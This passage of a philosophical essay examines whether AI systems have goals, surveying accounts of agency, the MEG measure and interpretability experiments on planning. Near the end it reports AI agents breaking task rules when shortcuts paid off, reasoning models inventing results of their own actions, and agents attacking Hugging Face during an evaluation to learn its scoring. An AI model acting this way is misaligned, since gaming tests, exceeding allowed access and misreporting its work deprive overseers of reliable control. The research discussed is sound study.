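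A finished thermostat is not an agent on this account. Levine gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. As the room gets colder, the thermostat runs the air conditioner more, which makes the room colder still. Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat *together with its designers* is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control an air conditioner. They say much the same about reinforcement learning programs. Training in a different environment would have produced a different program, but once training ends the program usually cannot adapt.

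That seems to support the view that an AI system's goals belong to its makers. The weights of Nora's booking system may also be fixed. But if she writes that the "Buy" button on a site now cancels orders, the system can avoid that button. Kenton and colleagues say that people can easily be told about such changes in ordinary language, and it would be odd not to count a system that adapts to the same sentence as an agent. Someone might object that only the text has changed, not the system's rule for turning text into actions. But Nora also relies on dispositions she already had when she responds to a warning.

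### A number for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. They call the answer maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG = max over *m* of E[Σ (ln *m*(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*))]

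Here *a* is the system's action, *s* is what it has observed and *n* is the number of actions open to it. Σ adds the results for all its decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. A utility function represents the goal by giving each outcome a score, and *m* is a model of how something with that goal might behave. Because incompetent systems can have goals too, there is a model for every achievable average score. Each model gets its average score but is otherwise as random as possible, and MEG uses whichever model predicts the system best.

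Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the mouse going towards the cheese, so the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, and one that moves at random has an MEG of 0.

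A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because this is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a minus sign could mark such cases. But Hershberger tested chicks with a food bowl that moved away when they ran towards it. A chick that always ran towards the bowl would get −0.69, as if it were trying to avoid food, when it presumably wanted the food and was wrong about how to get it.

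The measure also depends on the situation. A mouse that can only turn right because of a stiff neck gets the full 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right, but 0 if the cheese is on the left half the time. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the amount of evidence that behaviour gives for a goal, and there can be more evidence when there are more options. If Nora's system always picks the single best of 100 trains, its MEG for that goal is ln 100 = 4.6, but the higher score doesn't mean that it wants the ticket more than the mouse wants the cheese.

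When researchers don't know what the goal might be, they can search a set of utility functions for the one with the highest MEG. For example, they might do this with a video recommender that they suspect is trying to change people's tastes. But they have to restrict the set. If it contains every possible utility function, one of them will give the best score to exactly what the program did, and any program that behaves consistently will get the maximum MEG. The measure would then be no more informative than a table of everything Nora did today.

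### Training, profiles and living bodies

Patrick Butlin thinks that whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned. In *Machine learning, functions and goals* (2022), he compares supervised learning with reinforcement learning. Supervised learning, which can teach a program to label photographs, improves each output separately, while in reinforcement learning an output can be good because of what it leads to later. Butlin argues that both kinds of system meet Dretske's conditions for agency, since both learn to produce certain outputs in response to certain inputs. But he counts only reinforcement learners as agents, because only they learn to exploit the effects of what they do. In later work he argues that reinforcement learners that also use a model to look ahead can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

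The first stage of a language model's training resembles supervised learning, because the text supplies the right next word. By Butlin's standard, this stage wouldn't make the model an agent. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, and if they rewarded Nora's system for completing whole bookings, the system might qualify as an agent. On this view, a system gets its goals from its makers' training, so that training can't be the reason it has none.

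Leonard Dung profiles a system's agency along five dimensions, which *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) lists as goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world directly, and intentionality here means acting for reasons. Nora's system would score well on goal-directedness during a booking, but less well on autonomy, because it does nothing until she asks. (List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant.) A profile is more informative than a yes or no, but it leaves open how much of each dimension a system needs before the goal counts as its own.

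Enactivists ground agency in the way living things maintain themselves. On a widely used version of their view, an agent must set its own boundary rather than have an observer draw it. Its standards of success and failure must come from what it needs to keep existing, and it must actively regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. Fourie reports that Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied these conditions to current language models and concluded that they are not agents.

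Unlike the parrot argument, this objection doesn't also apply to people. Nora's system needs nothing from the trip in the way that she needs food, but wants aren't always tied to survival. People sometimes starve themselves for a cause, and someone whose breathing depends on a ventilator can want to see her sister as much as she ever did. The enactivist conditions seem to explain well why living things have needs, but it is less clear that something without needs cannot have goals.

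### Is there a fact about which goal a system has?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure like MEG shows how well a researcher's model fits a system, not a property the system has independently of that model.

A mouse's MEG is zero when nothing it does affects the outcome. This happens when there is no cheese, so looking for it works no better than wandering about. It also happens when the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. These cases are less of a problem for MEG than they seem, because zero is the right result for a measure of evidence. It would be the wrong result for a measure of wanting, since people can want things they can do nothing about.

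Their argument about how specifically to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. However we describe its goal, a slightly more specific description will also fit everything it has done so far. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse may look only for something yellow, and find cheese because of where it lives.

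A second agent makes measurement even harder. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away, the other has to judge whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other decides, and the calculations soon become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

Rajcic and Søgaard think looking inside a system doesn't solve the problem, because different systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then tried to train other classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights, but these did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, since the networks only sorted data points into groups, and classifiers trained on the networks' activity instead of their weights might have succeeded.

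The argument about detail also applies to people. When Nora reaches for her phone, she may want a message from her sister, or any message. We can find out by changing the situation, for example by seeing whether she still reaches for it when she knows the buzz came from her bank. A researcher could likewise offer the mouse something yellow that isn't cheese. Some questions about what Nora wants will still have no answer, because her wants were never that specific. Her goals are therefore partly vague, but there is still a fact about whether she wants to hear from her sister.

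Levine points out that we cannot infer both what a system wants and what it believes from its behaviour alone. A mouse that turns right may want the cheese and believe the cheese is on the right, or want to avoid the cheese and believe it is on the left. But if we know what a system wants, we can often infer what it believes from its behaviour. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that depends on this.

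Suppose a medical program has the goal of curing patients and must choose between two treatments. The first works only on patients with a hidden condition, and the second only on patients without it. We tell the program the probability that a patient has the condition, and we raise that probability until the program switches from the second treatment to the first. If it switches at 0.4, it must rate the two treatments as equally good at that probability. So 0.4 times its estimated cure rate for the first treatment among patients with the condition equals 0.6 times its estimated cure rate for the second among patients without it. The first estimate is therefore 1.5 times the second. Richens and Everitt showed that if an agent does well enough under every change of this general kind, we can recover an approximate causal model of the relevant part of the world from its choices. As Levine says,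 this doesn't show that the agent contains such a model.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. But they would rather watch how AI systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents, and look for features such as persistence without assuming that an internal goal causes them. This is a sensible way to find out whether a system is dangerous. But if a system persists in something, observers will still want to know what would make it stop, which is close to asking what its goal is.

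### The booking system under each account

The table applies each account to Nora's system, and then to Nora if she had booked the ticket herself.

| Account | Question | Nora's system | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Can we predict much of what it does by assuming that it wants the ticket? | Yes | Yes |
| List's three conditions | Is an explanation by goals and choices clearly the best, and do those goals make the difference? | Probably, if its representation of the task controls the booking | Yes |
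| Causal definition | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | Yes, if being told counts; otherwise only together with its training | Yes |
| MEG | How much better than chance does the goal predict its choices? | 4.6, if it always picks the best of 100 trains | 4.6, if she does too |
| Butlin's account | Did it learn from the later effects of what it did? | Only if its makers trained it that way | Yes |
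| Dung's five dimensions | How much of each does it have? | Strong on goal-directedness, weaker on autonomy | Strong on all five |
| Enactivism | Does it maintain itself? | No | Yes |
| Rajcic and Søgaard's view | Can we measure its goal objectively? | No | Presumably no |

The system has the strongest claim to a goal under accounts based on its behaviour, and a weaker claim under those that also require a certain history or body. None of the positive accounts rules out its having a goal merely because Nora supplied the goal or because the model learned from patterns in text.

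Most answers to this question assume we know which system we are talking about. Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix somebody's internet connection and works with models from several other companies. The goal might belong to each copy, to all the copies together or to the whole group. List says an agent is the whole system running on a computer, rather than the computer itself, but this doesn't tell us where one system ends and another begins. The answer would matter to a court, because Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty could deter an AI system that has goals, since it needs money and computing power to achieve them, but only if the penalty falls on the right system.

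Whether an AI system has goals of its own could also matter to the system itself. On the desire theory of welfare, someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, so if Nora's system wants to book the ticket, it may be slightly worse off when the booking fails. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that many theories of mental states, combined with leading theories of welfare, imply that some existing AI systems have wellbeing, which would give us a reason to consider their interests. People who think that only pleasure and pain matter will first ask whether the system feels anything. Meeting List's three conditions wouldn't settle that, since he thinks a system could meet them without having any experiences. Some desire theorists also count only the desires of conscious beings, or only desires for things wanted for their own sake,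 and the system may want the ticket only as a means to completing its task. Inferring welfare from the less demanding accounts of agency would be risky. A firm is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it would change its prices if its customers changed, but few people think that a firm has a welfare beyond that of the people in it.

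## What experiments have found about goals inside AI systems

On several accounts, whether Nora's booking system has a goal of its own depends on what goes on inside it. Researchers have started to look for plans inside trained networks, and to alter what they find to see whether behaviour changes. If such systems ran only on stored responses, each situation should bring up the next move or word directly, without any plan.

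### A planner that nobody built

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. One careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The network learned from rewards over 250 million moves, and its designers gave it no model of the game and no procedure for looking ahead. This kind of learning, called model-free, would keep Nora pressing the drinks-machine button after the lemonade had gone off. On a purely associative account, the network should therefore link each arrangement of the board to a move.

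The team trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict two things about each square from the network's activity: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information.

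The readings for all the squares together formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once, and sometimes a longer route replaced a blocked one. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before its first move, the readings predicted its later actions more accurately.

A network can carry information that it never uses, so the team also edited the plans to see whether the network's behavior changed. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. The figures in brackets are for random patterns of similar strength.

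| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk the long way round | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Push a box the long way round | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

Part of each edit pointed towards the long route, which makes the result a little less striking. But the network still had to find its way along the rest of it and finish the level. A network that had only a stored move for each board would be unlikely to do that.

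The evidence that the network compares plans before it settles on one is weaker, because it comes mostly from selected examples. The network is also small, and its world is simple. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in another kind of network, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

Even so, the result undermines the common inference that a machine or person that learns through reward must run on stored responses. Rewards strengthened whatever had worked, roughly as Thorndike's law of effect describes, and produced a system that plans. So even if Nora had learned everything she does through reward, it would not follow that she runs on stored responses.

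### A rhyme chosen before the line

Language models write one word at a time. If they worked purely by association, then in a rhyming couplet each word would prompt the next, and the model would look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected to find this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic.

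Researchers gave a language model a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which prepares for a comparison with an animal.

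When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. For example, it ended a couplet about a bot named Claude by calling him "helpful and green". In the carrot poem, a similar edit worked only at the line break.

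Hume would have recognised part of this process as association. The words "grab it" bring up a sound, and the sound brings up words that share it. But the word that will end the line then influences the words before it, so the line leads towards a particular ending. An associationist could call this another link, from "rabbit" to the phrases that usually come before animals. In that case, the links function as a plan, as they would if a chain of them kept Nora away from the drinks machine.

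The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the plan. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are the successes. The plan lasts for a single line of verse, so it is evidence that the model looks ahead, but not that it has any lasting desire.

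In another of their examples, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin" partly through a stored link between Dallas and Austin, and partly by first working out that the state was Texas. When the team replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

### A map and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, a grid drawn in text and had it move one step at a time towards a goal square. It made the best available move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that the model responded to familiar layouts.

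A probe of the model's activity correctly identified the contents of about 70 per cent of the squares. On average, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the grid the probe recovered. This suggests that the model often went wrong because it had a false picture of the grid, not because it lacked a goal. Some of that 58 per cent must be luck, though, because the model could move in only four directions.

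A second probe, used to predict the model's next moves, got five in a row right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When they removed the door, so that the key did nothing, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An associative account predicts this kind of error, because a cue that was useful during training can still affect behaviour where it is useless. The error resembles eating stale popcorn at the cinema, although the model left the key alone in most runs.

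The evidence for a plan is also weaker here than in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues changed the model's moves only when they edited its activity in every layer at once. Nobody has shown that the map they recovered guides the model, so the model could contain that information without using it.

### How hard models try

A system may have a plan and still not use its full abilities to carry it out. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested how fully eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic used their abilities to pursue a given goal. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could learn the blocks' heights only by measuring them, and each measurement was slightly off, so it needed to measure each block repeatedly.

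The team first tested how well each model could estimate a height when it had nothing else to do. From this they calculated how tall its towers would be if it used that skill fully, and scored it as follows:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose choosing blocks at random gives towers of 15 cm on average, and a model could reach 17 cm by using its skill fully. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75. A clumsy model that uses its skill fully scores 1, even if its towers are short.

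Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards something else. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to the maximum. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its skills allowed.

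A purely associative account would predict uneven results like these, with careful measuring in tasks about measuring and less elsewhere. It less easily explains why the models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks. Several models also used their abilities fully when they already had the heights and only had to divide the blocks into two equal towers.

A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the model may have goals that compete with the task. Developers may have trained it to give short answers and finish quickly, for example, which would discourage repeated measurement. People make similar compromises when they are tired. The scores are also a poor guide to current systems. The team ran its tests in March and April 2025 and left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models often invented the results of their own actions.

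### When the outcome loses its value

Outcome devaluation would give the most direct comparison with rats and people, but nobody seems to have published a close equivalent for a language model. Nora's system drops the booking when she writes that her sister is ill, which shows that it responds to what she writes, but not what would happen to a response that training had strengthened thousands of times. To find out, researchers would need to use rewards to train some copies of a model briefly and others at length to give the same response, then make the outcome worthless and see which copies stopped giving that response without further rewards to guide them. Models suit this design well because researchers can copy them exactly.

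Even if a model passed this test, the result would be hard to interpret. Language models have presumably read about rats that stop pressing a lever for food that made them ill, and a model might stop pressing because it is imitating what it read. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, raise this problem for experiments on anxiety and similar states. GPT-4 had scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about a trauma, and lower after a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other companies what a person would score after reading the same texts, and all three predicted the size of both changes. GPT-4's answers could therefore come from anxiety or from knowing what people say. None of the 43 studies they reviewed had ruled out the second explanation.

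When training has put a response into a model's weights, they suggest describing that training in words to a copy of the model that has not gone through it. If the copy behaves the same way, the training may have done no more than a description would. A devaluation experiment could use the same check.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) comes closest to testing contingency. In its first experiment, one copy of a model received a reward 90% of the time after giving a particular answer and 10% of the time after any other. A second copy received the same rewards regardless of its answers. The experiment tests whether copies that controlled their rewards learn faster later on, not whether a trained response declines once it stops having an effect.

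*Instrumental Choices* (2026) offers more indirect evidence from tasks in which AI agents could finish their work more easily by breaking a rule. They rarely did so, but making the shortcut more useful increased rule-breaking more than telling the agents the stakes were high did. Their behavior therefore depended partly on what breaking the rule would achieve, as the belief criterion for goal-directed action requires. The study found no direct evidence that the agents were planning strategically against their users.

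### The same preference in different words

If a model has a preference, rewording the question should not change it. Some recent results suggest that models meet this standard. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models' choices were almost perfectly transitive (a model that chose A over B and B over C also chose A over C). Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models for preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. The answers depended more on the model than on the wording of the question.

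*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how eight models ranked films. It compares rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Repeated runs of the same model scored between 0.83 and 0.93. For the four larger models, rankings from questions with similar meanings scored between 0.84 and 0.88. Agreement fell to about 0.3 when the question was which film to recommend to a general audience. That drop isn't much of a failure of consistency, because a critic might also love one film and recommend another.

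Other results are less favourable. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. When the researchers described the situation differently, some models changed their rate of choosing the long-term option by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely changed. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), six models judged flights, apartments and hotels for a person who had described their tastes, and gave conflicting judgments when asked different kinds of question. The second study is weaker evidence about the models' own preferences, since they were working out somebody else's.

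*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) draws on more than 1.2 million choices by five models, each tested in five settings typical of how people use them. The models' rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable across settings, but how much of one outcome a model would give up for another varied by large factors. A model might therefore have a fairly stable ordering of outcomes but no fixed measure of how much better one is than another.

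The consistency of a model's answers does not reliably show whether it has goals or only associations. Someone who links salt with pepper will give the same answer every time, and Block's machine could be perfectly consistent too. People often change their choices when the wording changes, and we don't conclude that they want nothing. A more informative test would be whether a model's stated preferences also guide what it does when it carries out a task.

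### Working out what the agents were after

Investigators faced this problem outside the laboratory after AI agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. In an August report on the incident, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers. Either aim could have led to the same actions, so the actions alone could not easily show which aim the agents had.

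According to Levine, the investigators relied on the reasoning the agents wrote to themselves as they worked. Such text is useful evidence, but it can mislead. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Inside the model, one process had estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Claude gave its explanation afterwards, whereas the agents wrote theirs while deciding what to do, so the agents' reasoning is more likely to have affected their actions. Even then, a system may not act on what it writes, as Gemini 1.5 Pro's single measurements show. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

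METR's interpretation could be tested in a closed simulation. Researchers could tell some agents exactly how the scoring works before they start, so that those agents would have no reason to break in to find out. If the informed agents did not try to break in and the others did, that would be much better evidence of what the agents were after than anything they wrote.
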